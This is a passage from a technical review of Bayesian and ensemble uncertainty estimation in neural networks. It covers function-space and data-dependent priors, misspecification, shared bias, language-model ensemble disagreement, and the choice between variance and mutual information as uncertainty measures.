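One remedy is to state the prior in terms of functions instead of weights. *laplax* (2025) explains that it is almost impossible to formulate a good prior for network weights because they have no obvious meaning. With a Gaussian process prior, the modeller can specify how quickly the function changes or whether it repeats.

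Fitting a network under such a prior is difficult. Variational inference normally minimises a KL divergence, but *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) recounts a proof that the divergence between a network's distribution over functions and a typical Gaussian process is infinite. This is because a network with finitely many weights can produce only a limited set of functions, and the Gaussian process gives that set zero probability.

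*Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) replaces the divergence with a finite version and compares the functions at a chosen set of "measurement points". The method's average rank at detecting unfamiliar tabular data was 1.5, compared with 2.9 for mean-field inference with a prior on the weights. On images, the results depended heavily on the choice of measurement points. D'Angelo and Henning had already pointed out that these methods impose the prior only on a region the modeller specifies, so the modeller has to know roughly where the unfamiliar inputs will be.

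Another approach is to change the network so that an ordinary weight prior produces the desired functions. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, do this by training the activation functions, and report that a single wide hidden layer can be enough.

Two papers from October 2026 put the prior on the data distribution. A prior on the weights can also lead to more spread where data are missing, since the one with τ = 1 gives a variance of 9.01 there and 0.01 where data are plentiful. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that weight priors in general "lack spatial awareness" and can't distinguish regions with data from empty ones. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) treats uncertainty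 about the weights as a consequence of uncertainty about the data distribution. Each sampled distribution mixes real examples with imagined ones from a base distribution, and a network fitted to it counts as one posterior sample. With a prior strength of α and n real examples, the imagined share averages α/(α + n), or 1% if α = 1 and n = 99. An empty region has only imagined examples, so the spread there depends on the outcomes the modeller built into the base distribution.

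### Randomized prior functions

Osband and colleagues proposed a simpler way to make an ensemble's members disagree where there are no data. Each member is the sum of a trainable network and a second network with fixed random weights. Training makes the sum fit the data, so the trainable part has to cancel the random part at the training inputs. At other inputs the trainable part may not cancel the random part, and then the members disagree.

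In the example with two features, let each member's fixed part be ax₁ + bx₂, with a and b drawn from the prior. The trainable weight on x₂ has no effect on the training error, so weight decay holds it at zero. The member's total weight on x₂ is therefore b, and the ensemble's variance at x₂ = 3 includes the correct 9τ² term. In an ordinary ensemble with weight decay, every member's weight on x₂ is zero, so this term is missing.

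Osband and colleagues found that ensembles with the random functions did clearly better than ensembles without them. *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Operator Networks using Randomized Priors* (2022) cites a theoretical result that such networks give conservative uncertainty estimates. But any such guarantee is relative to a prior, and the usual prior, a random ReLU network, can be a poor choice.

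Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues tested this in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026), using curves with training points in three tight clusters. Both an ordinary ensemble and one with random ReLU networks lost their uncertainty between the clusters. The random ReLU functions were nearly straight lines, so a trainable network that cancels one at the clusters tends to cancel it between them too. With random sums of cosine waves instead, which approximate a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, the uncertainty grew with distance from the data.

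This was a favourable test, because the true curves also came from a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel. For most problems, nobody knows the right length scale. Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose it by trial runs in each environment of their reinforcement learning experiments, where an agent learns by acting. They tried four values, and the best was 1 in three environments and 7.5 in the other two.

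### Priors that depend on the data

Izmailov and colleagues proposed a remedy for dead pixels that uses the training inputs but not their labels. Their "EmpCov" prior gives the first-layer weights the covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant. Weights in directions where the inputs never vary then have a prior variance of only ε. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the prior raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, but it helped little when the images were corrupted by brightness changes or fog.

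The EmpCov prior improves accuracy by removing most of the spread in directions the training data doesn't vary in. In the example with two features, an ε of 0.0001 makes the added variance at x₂ = 3 equal to 0.0009, however large the true effect of x₂. Removing this spread is sensible for corrupted photographs, since the corruption doesn't change the label, and the new prior also improved calibration there. Removing it would be dangerous if the unseen feature changed the right answer.

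Other methods make the opposite assumption, that a network should be uncertain about whatever is new. *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* (2018) adds noise to the training inputs and trains the network to be uncertain about the noisy copies, on the hypothesis that it will then also be uncertain about inputs farther from the training data. A related technique, outlier exposure, uses real images from other data sets. Li and colleagues found that it helped a CIFAR-10 classifier detect most kinds of unseen object, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar objects.

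Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, let the prior depend on the test input, so the distribution over the weights changes with each input. For two classes, the test input multiplies the prior by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network assigns to one class. This factor favours weights that predict probabilities close to 50%, which can make the averaged prediction less confident. But it also pulls the sampled networks towards the same prediction, so it would not by itself increase their disagreement.

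In simulations, their method correctly gave higher uncertainty in a gap in the training data. It was also the most accurate of four methods in six image experiments, and had the lowest or comparable error in three regressions. But in those nine experiments, about 10% of the training data came from the group that dominated the test set, so the test inputs were rare in training rather than new. The main results also measure prediction error, which doesn't show whether the spread was the right size.

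## Can the samples agree and still be wrong?

Posterior samples can agree almost completely on a wrong prediction, even for inputs like those in the training data. One cause is misspecification, in which no setting of the weights reproduces the true process. Another is a prior or training procedure that pulls every sample away from the true process, even though the network could represent it. The spread measures how much the samples differ from one another, so an error they all share does not increase it.

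### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the true process is y = x² + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and x is uniform between −1 and 1. A modeller fits a one-weight model, y = wx + noise, with the correct noise variance and a Gaussian prior on w with variance 1. The posterior variance of w is 1/(1 + Σxᵢ²). Since x² averages 1/3, this is about 3/n when the number of data points, n, is large.

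The posterior mean is Σxᵢyᵢ/(1 + Σxᵢ²). It approaches zero because x times x², or x³, averages to zero over the interval. A rising line would fit the right half of the curve better but the left half worse. The samples therefore gather around w = 0 and predict about 0 at x = 1, where the true mean is 1.

| Training examples (n) | Standard deviation of the samples' predictions at x = 1 | Error at x = 1 | Error in standard deviations |
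| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.17 | about 1 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | about 1 | 58 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0017 | about 1 | 580 |

Averaged over all inputs, the predictive variance is 1/n and the squared error is 0.2. At n = 10,000, the squared error is 2,000 times the predictive variance.

In this example the spread at least ranks the inputs correctly, but only because the spread and the error both happen to grow with distance from zero. If the true curve were x² − 1, the samples would still gather at w = 0, but the error would be largest at x = 0, where the spread is zero because every sample makes the same prediction.

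### What the posterior converges to

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved the general result that when the model is wrong, the posterior gathers at the weights w* whose predictions have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. With Gaussian noise of fixed variance, these are the weights with the lowest mean squared error, which is why the posterior above gathers at zero.

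Near w*, the posterior approaches a Gaussian with covariance V⁻¹/n, where V is the curvature of the divergence at w*. If the model is correct, V is the Fisher information, and the result reduces to the ordinary Bernstein–von Mises theorem. The variance falls as 1/n for correct and incorrect models alike, so a researcher can't use that decline to tell whether the model is correct.

The width can also be wrong as a measure of uncertainty about w* itself. The maximum-likelihood estimate varies from one training set to another with covariance

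V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n

where J is the covariance of the derivative of the log-likelihood at w*. Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance. In a correct model J equals V, the product reduces to V⁻¹, and the posterior is as wide as the estimate's typical error. In a wrong model J and V can differ.

For the line fitted to the curve, V is 1/3. The derivative at w = 0 is xy, or x³ plus x times the noise, and its variance is 1/7 + 1/3 = 10/21. The sandwich formula then gives 9 × 10/21, or about 4.3. The estimate therefore has a variance of about 4.3/n, while the posterior's is only 3/n. As a result, a 95% interval from the posterior contains the best slope about 90% of the time.

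The mismatch can be much larger. Kleijn and van der Vaart describe a model that estimates a mean and assumes a variance of 1 when the data have variance σ². With n data points, the posterior's standard deviation is 1/√n, but the estimate's is σ/√n. If σ is 3, a 95% credible interval contains the true mean only 49% of the time, and if σ is 1/3, it almost always does. More data do not help, because both standard deviations shrink at the same rate.

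The theorem requires a single best w* and an invertible curvature matrix, so it does not apply directly to neural networks, whose weights are not identifiable. Kleijn and van der Vaart note that the behaviour becomes much more complicated when several settings are equally good. Suppose a coin is fair, but a modeller allows only two hypotheses, that it lands heads with probability 1/4 or with probability 3/4, which are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three, and each tail divides them by three, so the logarithm of the odds follows a random walk. After 10,000 tosses, the posterior gives one of the hypotheses more than 95% probability in about 98% of experiments, and chance determines which one.

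### Bias in flexible networks

A neural network can bend, so it could fit x² closely. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) argue in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that flexible networks still have a shared error of another kind. They start from the bias–variance decomposition. Let f(x) be the true mean, f̂(x) a trained network's prediction and f̄(x) the average of such predictions over training sets and random seeds. The gap between an outcome and a prediction is

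y − f̂ = (y − f) + (f − f̄) + (f̄ − f̂)

The three parts are uncorrelated, so the expected squared error is the sum of their mean squares:

σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̄(x))² + Var[f̂(x)]

The first term is the noise, the second is the squared bias and the third is the variance. Jiménez and colleagues count both bias and variance as epistemic, because a better model or more data could reduce either. An ensemble's spread can estimate only the variance, and usually only the part that comes from random seeds.

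They divide the bias into two parts. Approximation error comes from a model that cannot represent the truth, like the straight line. Estimation bias comes from finite data and from regularization, which includes weight decay, early stopping, dropout and priors on the weights. Regularization makes training on limited data possible by restricting how strongly a network responds to individual examples. This lowers the variance but raises the bias, so a researcher who looks only at the spread of the samples will see the uncertainty fall.

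This can happen even when the model is correct, as in the one-weight model. Suppose every input is 1 and the true weight is 10. After nine examples, the posterior mean is 9 on average because the prior pulls it towards zero. The bias is 1, but the posterior standard deviation is only 0.32.

An exact posterior does allow for some bias, however. If the true weight is drawn from the prior, the squared bias after nine examples averages 0.01 and the variance of the estimate is 0.09, which add up to the posterior variance of 0.1. The posterior is too narrow in the first case because a true weight of 10 lies ten standard deviations from the prior mean. So the claim that these methods leave out bias is too strong for exact Bayesian inference with a suitable prior, but it is a fair criticism of ensembles and of priors chosen without considering the problem.

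### When error looks like noise

Many networks output a noise variance s as well as a mean. For a given input, training minimises

r/(2s) + ½ log s

where r is the average squared gap between the outcomes and the predicted mean. The minimum is at s = r, and r equals the true noise variance plus the squared error of the mean. The network therefore reports its own error as noise. If the straight-line model could also fit a noise variance for each input, it would report 2 at x = 1 instead of 1. The total would be right, but the label would suggest that nothing could improve the prediction, when a curved model would halve the variance.

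Jiménez and colleagues tested this on a curve that swings up and down more than seven times between x = 0 and x = 0.4 and is smooth after that. The noise has variance x⁴, so it is almost absent where the curve is hard to learn. They trained ensembles of ten networks, each with four hidden layers of 100 neurons, on 50, 100 or 500 points. For x below 0.4, the networks missed the swings and greatly overestimated the noise, yet their predictions differed little. The differences shrank as the training set grew, although the predictions there remained badly wrong.

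Researchers compared several methods by simulating new training sets and measuring each method's average bias. Their table lists these biases beside the square root of each average variance, so that both are in the same units.

| Method | Spread, 100 points | Bias, 100 points | Spread, 500 points | Bias, 500 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep ensemble | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
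| Dropout | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Variational inference | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Laplace approximation | 2.05 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 1.46 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

For ensembles and dropout, the spread was smaller than the bias at both sizes, while the Laplace approximation and HMC had far more spread than bias. Jiménez and colleagues attribute this large spread to a failure to learn the process. With 100 points, the HMC networks predicted an average noise level of about 9, roughly ten times what the ensembles predicted. The HMC chains had only 200 samples, so the result doesn't show how wide the exact posterior would be.

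The effect was weaker on real data. Jiménez and colleagues predicted the logarithm of the duration of New York taxi trips, training each method on 1% of 1.2 million trips. They estimated a reference noise level by training five networks on all the trips. A deep ensemble overestimated the noise more where its predictions were worse, but on average its noise variance was only 0.3% above the reference. The reference itself may be too high, since it includes any error those five networks share.

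They advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty and checking for bias separately on held-out data. The HMC and Laplace results show that an estimate can also be too high, so treating it as a lower bound is safer for ensembles than for methods in general. Checking for bias works only if we look at where the errors occur. In the straight-line example, the held-out squared error averages 1.2, which could equally come from a perfect model with noise variance 1.2. But near x = 1 and x = −1 the outcomes are on average about 1 above the predictions, which noise would not cause.

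### Errors built into the architecture

Networks of the same design can share an error because the design biases them all towards the same functions. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that separately trained graph networks, which repeatedly combine information from neighbouring points, converge to very similar functions. Their predictions stayed similar even when the inputs shifted and their errors grew, and combining the networks improved the log-likelihood by less than 3%. On one data set, PEMS, a Gaussian process on the same kind of graph gave much higher estimates of epistemic uncertainty and predicted better. The paper attributes part of the agreement to the networks' smoothing across neighbours.

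Young proves more generally that disagreement within an ensemble is less than the epistemic uncertainty where the training objective determines the prediction. Young also shows that where the objective doesn't determine the prediction, the disagreement comes from random variation in the starting weights, carried through training, and its size is set by a training setting.

Both cases appear in the earlier model with two features, in which x₂ is always zero in training. Suppose each member starts from random weights with standard deviation α and trains by gradient descent without weight decay. Every member reaches the same w₁, as in the one-weight model. But training never changes w₂, so at x₂ = 3 their predictions have a variance of 9α², whatever the true effect of x₂. Young notes that ensemble members can become posterior samples if their starting weights come from the prior and training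 keeps them anchored to it, as in the modification by Osband and colleagues.

### Visible and invisible error in language models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much of language models' error shows up as disagreement. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual token. Part of this loss is irreducible because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is reducible, and they treat it as epistemic uncertainty when the model is well calibrated. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a model that ignores the context and gives each word its overall frequency is perfectly calibrated but lacks nearly all the knowledge it could have. They checked calibration by fitting corrections to the predictions of 45 public models, which reduced the loss by less than 0.34%.

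To combine an ensemble, they averaged the members' log-probabilities and rescaled the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The combined prediction has a lower loss than the average member, and they call the difference the spread. This gives an exact split:

average member loss − irreducible loss = spread + (ensemble loss − irreducible loss)

The spread is the part of the reducible loss that we can compute without knowing the truth, and it is zero when the members agree. The last term is the error that remains after combining the members, which we can't compute without the truth. For example, the two networks that gave "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a combined prediction of 0.5 and a spread of 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), whether the animal is a cat or a dog.

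The same split holds for squared error. In the straight-line example with n = 10,000, posterior samples have an average squared error of 1.0003 at x = 1, of which 0.0003 is visible and 1 is invisible.

They used three public model families, Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, which include models that differ only in their random seeds. They also paired models of similar size from two generations of Qwen, and trained small models of their own that predict text one byte at a time. The test text was 96 passages from an August 2026 web crawl, chosen to reduce overlap with the models' training data. The table gives results in nats per byte for the smallest and largest seed ensembles in three of the main series. These results are based on an assumed irreducible loss of 0.334 and adjusted for the number of models in each ensemble.

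| Family | Weights per model | Visible part | Invisible part | Visible share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | 14 million | 0.047 | 0.534 | 8.1% |
| Pythia | 405 million | 0.030 | 0.224 | 11.7% |
| DataDecide (C4 text) | 7 million | 0.038 | 0.692 | 5.3% |
| DataDecide (C4 text) | 1.28 billion | 0.021 | 0.155 | 11.8% |
| Delphi | 447 million | 0.031 | 0.300 | 9.3% |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 0.016 | 0.096 | 14.4% |

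Across all the seed ensembles, disagreement accounted for about 5% to 15% of the reducible loss. As models grew, the part of the loss that disagreement misses fell faster than disagreement did, with power-law exponents of 0.17 to 0.33 compared with about 0.08 to 0.20, so disagreement's share rose. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that disagreement falls slowly because it persists on hard tokens. In the Pythia models, disagreement fell fastest where the next token was easy to predict.

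To test whether more data reduces disagreement, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained their own small models, completing a full learning-rate schedule for each amount of data. The public models don't allow a clean test because their learning rates changed during training. Disagreement changed little between about 25 and 400 bytes of text per weight, whereas a variance that fell as 1/n would have dropped 16-fold. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore argue that the power laws of Rosso and colleagues describe only the visible part of epistemic uncertainty.

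The invisible part includes errors from limited capacity and errors the members shared because they had the same limited data or the same imperfect training, so it doesn't measure misspecification alone. These ensembles also varied mainly in their seeds, so an exact posterior over the same architecture could have a different visible share.

### How much depends on the irreducible loss?

Nobody knows the true irreducible loss of web text. The spread doesn't depend on it, but the visible share does. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it by fitting power laws to both parts of the loss, which gave a best value of 0.317 nats per byte and a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The upper limit is the lowest loss that any model they tested achieved on this text, that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. The lower limit depends on the power laws being right. For the smallest and largest Delphi models, their measurements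 give these visible shares:

| Assumed irreducible loss | 447 million weights | 9.7 billion weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

If the irreducible loss is at the bottom of its estimated range, the visible share barely rises with size, and at an irreducible loss of zero the share falls. Zero is implausible because it would mean that web text is perfectly predictable, but the trend reverses below a threshold between 0.14 and 0.20, depending on the family. The finding that most of the reducible loss is invisible holds for every value in the table, so it is much more secure than the finding that the visible share grows.

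A second method treats a stronger model's predictions as the truth instead of assuming a single value. For the smaller Qwen pairs, for example, the stronger model was a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. The visible share again rose with size overall, but its level depended on which stronger model was used.

Disagreement also helped find contexts where the models' error was high. For the largest models in the four public families, it explained 27% to 54% of the variation in estimated error between contexts, while the entropy of a single model's prediction explained 10% to 27%. For the small byte-level models, entropy explained more than disagreement did. So disagreement can help rank predictions by error even when it captures only a small share of that error.

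### Losing and adding disagreement

Training several language models from scratch is expensive, so researchers often train one model most of the way and then let copies continue separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured what this costs in their byte-level models. If the copies share a fraction s of the training, the share of the disagreement that they lose, compared with fully independent models, is about

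0.857 × s^0.445

Copies that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement, and copies that separate after 90% of it would lose about 82%. When the copies trained only small added matrices (LoRA), disagreement fell by a further factor of two to four, though part of that drop may come from a change of optimizer. These results suggest that methods which sample around a single trained network miss much of even the uncertainty that shows up as disagreement.

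Rewarding an ensemble's members for disagreeing does not remove the errors they share. In one test, such a reward raised disagreement by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but the members' own predictions got worse. This offset 93% to 106% of the added disagreement, so the ensemble's loss hardly changed. The reward mostly created new errors that cancelled out in the ensemble's average.

### Error against known probabilities

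Uncertainty about the irreducible loss disappears if researchers build the world that generates the data. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues did this with normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that turn an image into Gaussian noise and back. Because each step is invertible, one can calculate the exact probability density that a flow gives to any image. They trained one flow each on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, then used the flows to generate labelled images. For each image, Bayes' rule turns the three densities into the exact probability of each class. (They call these probabilities the posterior, but they concern an image's label, not a network's weights.)

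The irreducible loss in this artificial world is 0.012 nats, and the best possible accuracy is 99.77%. A classifier could in principle remove any loss above 0.012 nats.

| Reducible error (nats) | 100 images | 1,000 images | 5,000 images | 10,000 images | 40,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| Vision transformer | 0.131 | 0.141 | 0.099 | 0.117 | 0.117 |

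The ResNet's error fell sixfold, while the vision transformer's barely fell and ended at about ten times the irreducible loss. The transformer has several times as many weights as the ResNet, so it did not lack capacity. Khorasani and colleagues attribute its persistent error to the lack of pretraining, which would make it an estimation bias rather than an approximation error.

Even the ResNet improved much more slowly than 1/n. Its exponent, estimated from the table, is about 0.3, and the exponents reported for five other networks, trained on up to 10,000 images, range from 0.03 to 0.135. This gap suggests that the exponent depends heavily on the network and the training settings.

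They measured the error of single classifiers, not the disagreement between classifiers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the error an ensemble would reveal. They recommend using ensemble disagreement to track the reducible error in practice but did not test this. Training several classifiers on the same generated images would test it without assuming an irreducible loss. The results would still be about generated images, which are smoother than real photographs and come from only three classes.

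### Do wider models solve the problem?

The usual reply is that modern networks are flexible enough to make misspecification unimportant. *JUCAL* (2026) accepts that ensembles of overly simple models count approximation error as noise, but argues that this inconsistency "vanishes when sufficiently expressive models are chosen". Wilson and Izmailov (2020) made a broader case for flexible models in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*. They distinguish the functions a model can represent from those its prior favours, and argue that a good model can represent a very wide range of functions but favours simple ones.

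The reply works in the example of the curve. Adding a constant and then a squared term to the straight line gives these averages over the inputs:

| Model | Lowest possible squared error | Predictive variance at n = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| wx | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| a + wx | 0.089 | 0.0002 |
| a + wx + bx² | 0 | 0.0003 |

Including the squared term removes the shared error and slightly increases the spread. The posterior variance then matches the actual error, as the Bernstein–von Mises theorem requires.

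But a model can include the truth and still give too much weight to the wrong functions. Wilson and Izmailov's example of a flexible model that favours simple functions is a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel. Suppose the true function comes from such a process with a length scale of 1, but the modeller assumes 10. After one noise-free observation, the modeller's posterior variance at a distance of 3 is 0.09, as before, but the squared error there averages about 1.9. More data will eventually correct this, because the prior gives some probability to functions close to any continuous curve. Until then, the samples agree too closely between observations.

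The language-model results support a weaker version of the reply. The invisible part shrinks as models grow, and by more than the visible part in every family, under the best estimate of the irreducible loss. The vision transformer shows that extra capacity doesn't guarantee this when training is poor. At the sizes measured so far, most of the remaining error is still invisible. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues extended their fitted curves to a trillion weights, the visible share reached only 13% to 33%, depending on the family.

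## Is variance the right thing to read off the samples?

Even if a model is correct and the samples come from its exact posterior, we still have to choose which number to compute from them. Predictive variance is a sensible choice when the loss is squared error. Weight variance is a poor measure of ignorance about outcomes, and a measure of spread alone is not enough to determine whether an action is safe.

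### What a measure of ignorance should do

A measure of ignorance should be zero when the learner knows the truth, fall as relevant evidence arrives, and not depend on how the modeller writes the model down.

Weight variance can stay high after the data have determined the function, and rescaling an input changes the variance without changing any prediction. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) similarly criticizes weight entropy because it need not correspond to how much the predictions could improve.

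Predictive variance and mutual information are both zero when every sampled network makes the same prediction, which may still be wrong if the model is wrong. But predictive variance depends only on the mean of each network's prediction. Suppose half of the sampled networks predict that a price will not move, and the other half predict that it will rise or fall by 1 with equal probability. The mean change is zero for both halves, so the predictive variance is zero. The mutual information is 1 bit, because seeing whether the price moves would show which half is right.

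With exact inference, neither variance nor mutual information can rise on average as data arrive, but a single observation can move them in opposite directions. If the coin with a uniform prior lands heads after nine tails, the variance of the probability of heads rises from 0.0069 to 0.0107, while the mutual information between that probability and the next toss falls slightly, from 0.0554 to 0.0551 bits. The head makes the coin's bias less certain, but it also makes the tosses look noisier, and mutual information is roughly the variance relative to the noise.

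Neither predictive variance nor mutual information depends on how the modeller scales the weights, but predictive variance depends on the scale of the outcome. If two networks give an event probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the variance of those probabilities is 0.0025, far more than the 0.00009 for a pair that gives 0.98 and 0.999. On the log-odds scale, the first pair has the smaller variance, 0.04 compared with 2.3. Mutual information is the same on both scales.

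| Property | Weight variance | Predictive variance | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero once the function is known | No | Yes | Yes |
| Detects disagreement about noise | Not reliably | No | Yes |
| Falls to zero with enough relevant data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unaffected by the scale of the weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unaffected by the scale of the outcome | No | No | Yes |

### Does mutual information measure ignorance or conflict?

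By these standards mutual information looks best, but it has critics. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, list properties that uncertainty measures for classifiers should have. Three of them cause most of the trouble:

- Epistemic uncertainty is highest when the learner's belief about the class probabilities is uniform.
- Spreading a belief out without moving its mean never lowers epistemic uncertainty. In a strict version, it always raises it.
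- Shifting a belief without changing its spread leaves epistemic uncertainty the same.

Suppose a classifier's distribution over the probability of "cat" is uniform between 0 and 1. The mutual information is then 0.28 bits. If the distribution instead puts half its weight on 0 and half on 1, the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum. Wimmer and colleagues think the first case should score higher, because the uniform distribution represents complete ignorance, while the second distribution rules out any randomness in the label. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

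Predictive variance ranks the two beliefs in the same order, at 0.083 for the uniform belief and 0.25 for the belief split between 0 and 1. Moving each probability p in the uniform belief to 1 with probability p, and otherwise to 0, produces the split belief without changing the mean. The strict rule about spreading therefore makes the split belief more uncertain, so no measure can both obey that rule and be highest for the uniform belief. It seems better to give up the requirement that the uniform belief be highest, since a belief that is uniform over probabilities is not uniform over log-odds.

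Mutual information changes when a belief shifts without changing width. Wimmer and colleagues report 0.04 bits for a belief that is uniform between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.08 bits for one that is uniform between 0.45 and 0.85. But averaging the entropy over each interval gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so the change is real but small in this example. It is larger near 0 or 1, and a uniform belief between 0.6 and 1 gives 0.068 bits.

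They also claim that mutual information can fall when a belief spreads out around the same mean. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), who include Wimmer, prove in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* that it can't. Mutual information is the average KL divergence of the hypotheses from their mean. For a fixed mean, this divergence is a convex function of the hypothesis, so spreading the hypotheses out never lowers the average. The example in the original paper moves from a belief split between 0.45 and 0.95 to a uniform one, which changes the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, and mutual information rises from 0.24 to 0.28 bits rather than falling.

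Another objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of epistemic uncertainty and noise. Before any data arrive, an ideal measure would arguably put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum. If those maximums are equal, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty gives zero noise, even if the outcome is a coin flip. Wimmer and colleagues therefore suggest that the difference is at best a lower bound on the true noise.

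In their experiments with MNIST and CIFAR-10, the noise estimate fell in three out of four cases as the training set grew. More images can't make the labels less random, so the estimate evidently includes some epistemic uncertainty. Their test with images shrunk to as little as 3 × 3 pixels is less convincing. Accuracy collapsed while the ensembles' epistemic estimates stayed low, but those low estimates may be correct, since more images that small wouldn't restore the missing detail.

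### The case for variance

Sale and colleagues also propose using variance for classifiers. For each class, they take the variance of its probability across the posterior, then add up the variances, weighting them if some classes matter more. The sum satisfies the strict rule about spreading, and it doesn't change when a belief shifts. Like mutual information, it isn't highest for a uniform belief.

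A separate variance for each class is useful. If only one subtype of a disease calls for an expensive treatment, a doctor needs to know how uncertain the model is about that subtype. A single mutual information for all the classes would not show this, although one could also compute mutual information for each class.

In practice the two measures perform about equally well. Sale and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks and used each measure to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

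| Training data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC, variance | AUROC, mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.882 | 0.895 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 0.959 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.761 | 0.760 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The last row is suspicious, because CIFAR-10.2 is a new collection of images from the same ten classes and should be hard to tell from CIFAR-10. Different image preparation might explain the result. Mutual information's lead on KMNIST is about twice the standard deviation between runs, while the differences on MNIST and SVHN are smaller than one standard deviation.

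It isn't obvious that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should stay the same when every hypothesis's probability shifts by the same amount. Two hypotheses that give an event probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 have the same variance as two that give it 0 and 0.1, but the mutual information is 0.007 bits for the first pair and 0.052 bits for the second. Someone forecasting turnout may not care about the difference, but someone insuring against a disaster should care a great deal whether it is impossible or has a 10% chance of happening.

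### Starting from a decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that this choice isn't arbitrary, because it follows from the decision that the prediction is for. Let a be an action, z the unknown outcome and ℓ(a, z) the loss. The uncertainty in a belief p is the lowest expected loss that the learner thinks it can achieve:

h(p) = minₐ E[ℓ(a, z)]

If the action is a point prediction and the loss is squared error, the best action is the mean, and its expected loss is the variance. If the action is a full probability distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, the best action is p itself, and its expected loss is the entropy. Two people who use the same network for different purposes may therefore need different measures.

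The reducible part is the expected fall in h after more data, so it depends on the loss, how the learner updates, and which data it will collect. In the one-weight model with squared error, h at x = 1 is 1.1 after nine examples. With unlimited further examples it would fall to 1, so the reducible part is 0.1, which equals the predictive variance. Nine further examples would lower h by 0.047. Young's unknown bit also fits this definition, because uncertainty about it is reducible only if the learner can collect data from the second place.

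This gives predictive variance a clear meaning, but it is still the model's forecast about itself. Suppose a learner has a uniform prior over a coin's probability of heads and has not yet tossed it. The mutual information is 0.28 bits, which is how much the learner expects unlimited tosses to reduce the entropy of its prediction. The actual reduction will be zero if the coin is fair and 1 bit if it always lands heads.

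Bickford Smith and colleagues measured such errors in simple models with exact inference, after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations. Mutual information was often a poor estimate of the long-run fall in entropy when there were few observations. It was a better estimate of the information that one more observation actually gave about the parameters. They suggest this is why it works well for choosing training examples, where only the next few labels matter.

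The main difficulty with their approach is that the loss is often unknown, especially for a general-purpose model. They also stress that a model's own uncertainty is separate from its performance, which someone has to check against outside data. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) tries to combine the two by adding a bias term, measured against an outside reference, to the risk itself.

### Conflicting definitions

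The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists seven schools of thought about the two kinds of uncertainty. For the belief split between 0 and 1, a measure of disagreement gives the highest possible epistemic uncertainty, while a count of plausible hypotheses gives almost the lowest, because only two are left. A measure based on distance from the training data could give any value. Kirchhof and colleagues attribute the low value to the properties listed by Wimmer and colleagues, but the rule about spreading implies the opposite.

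The schools also disagree about how to classify the error from fitting a straight line to a curve. Some call it aleatoric because no amount of data would remove it, while others call it epistemic because a curved model would.

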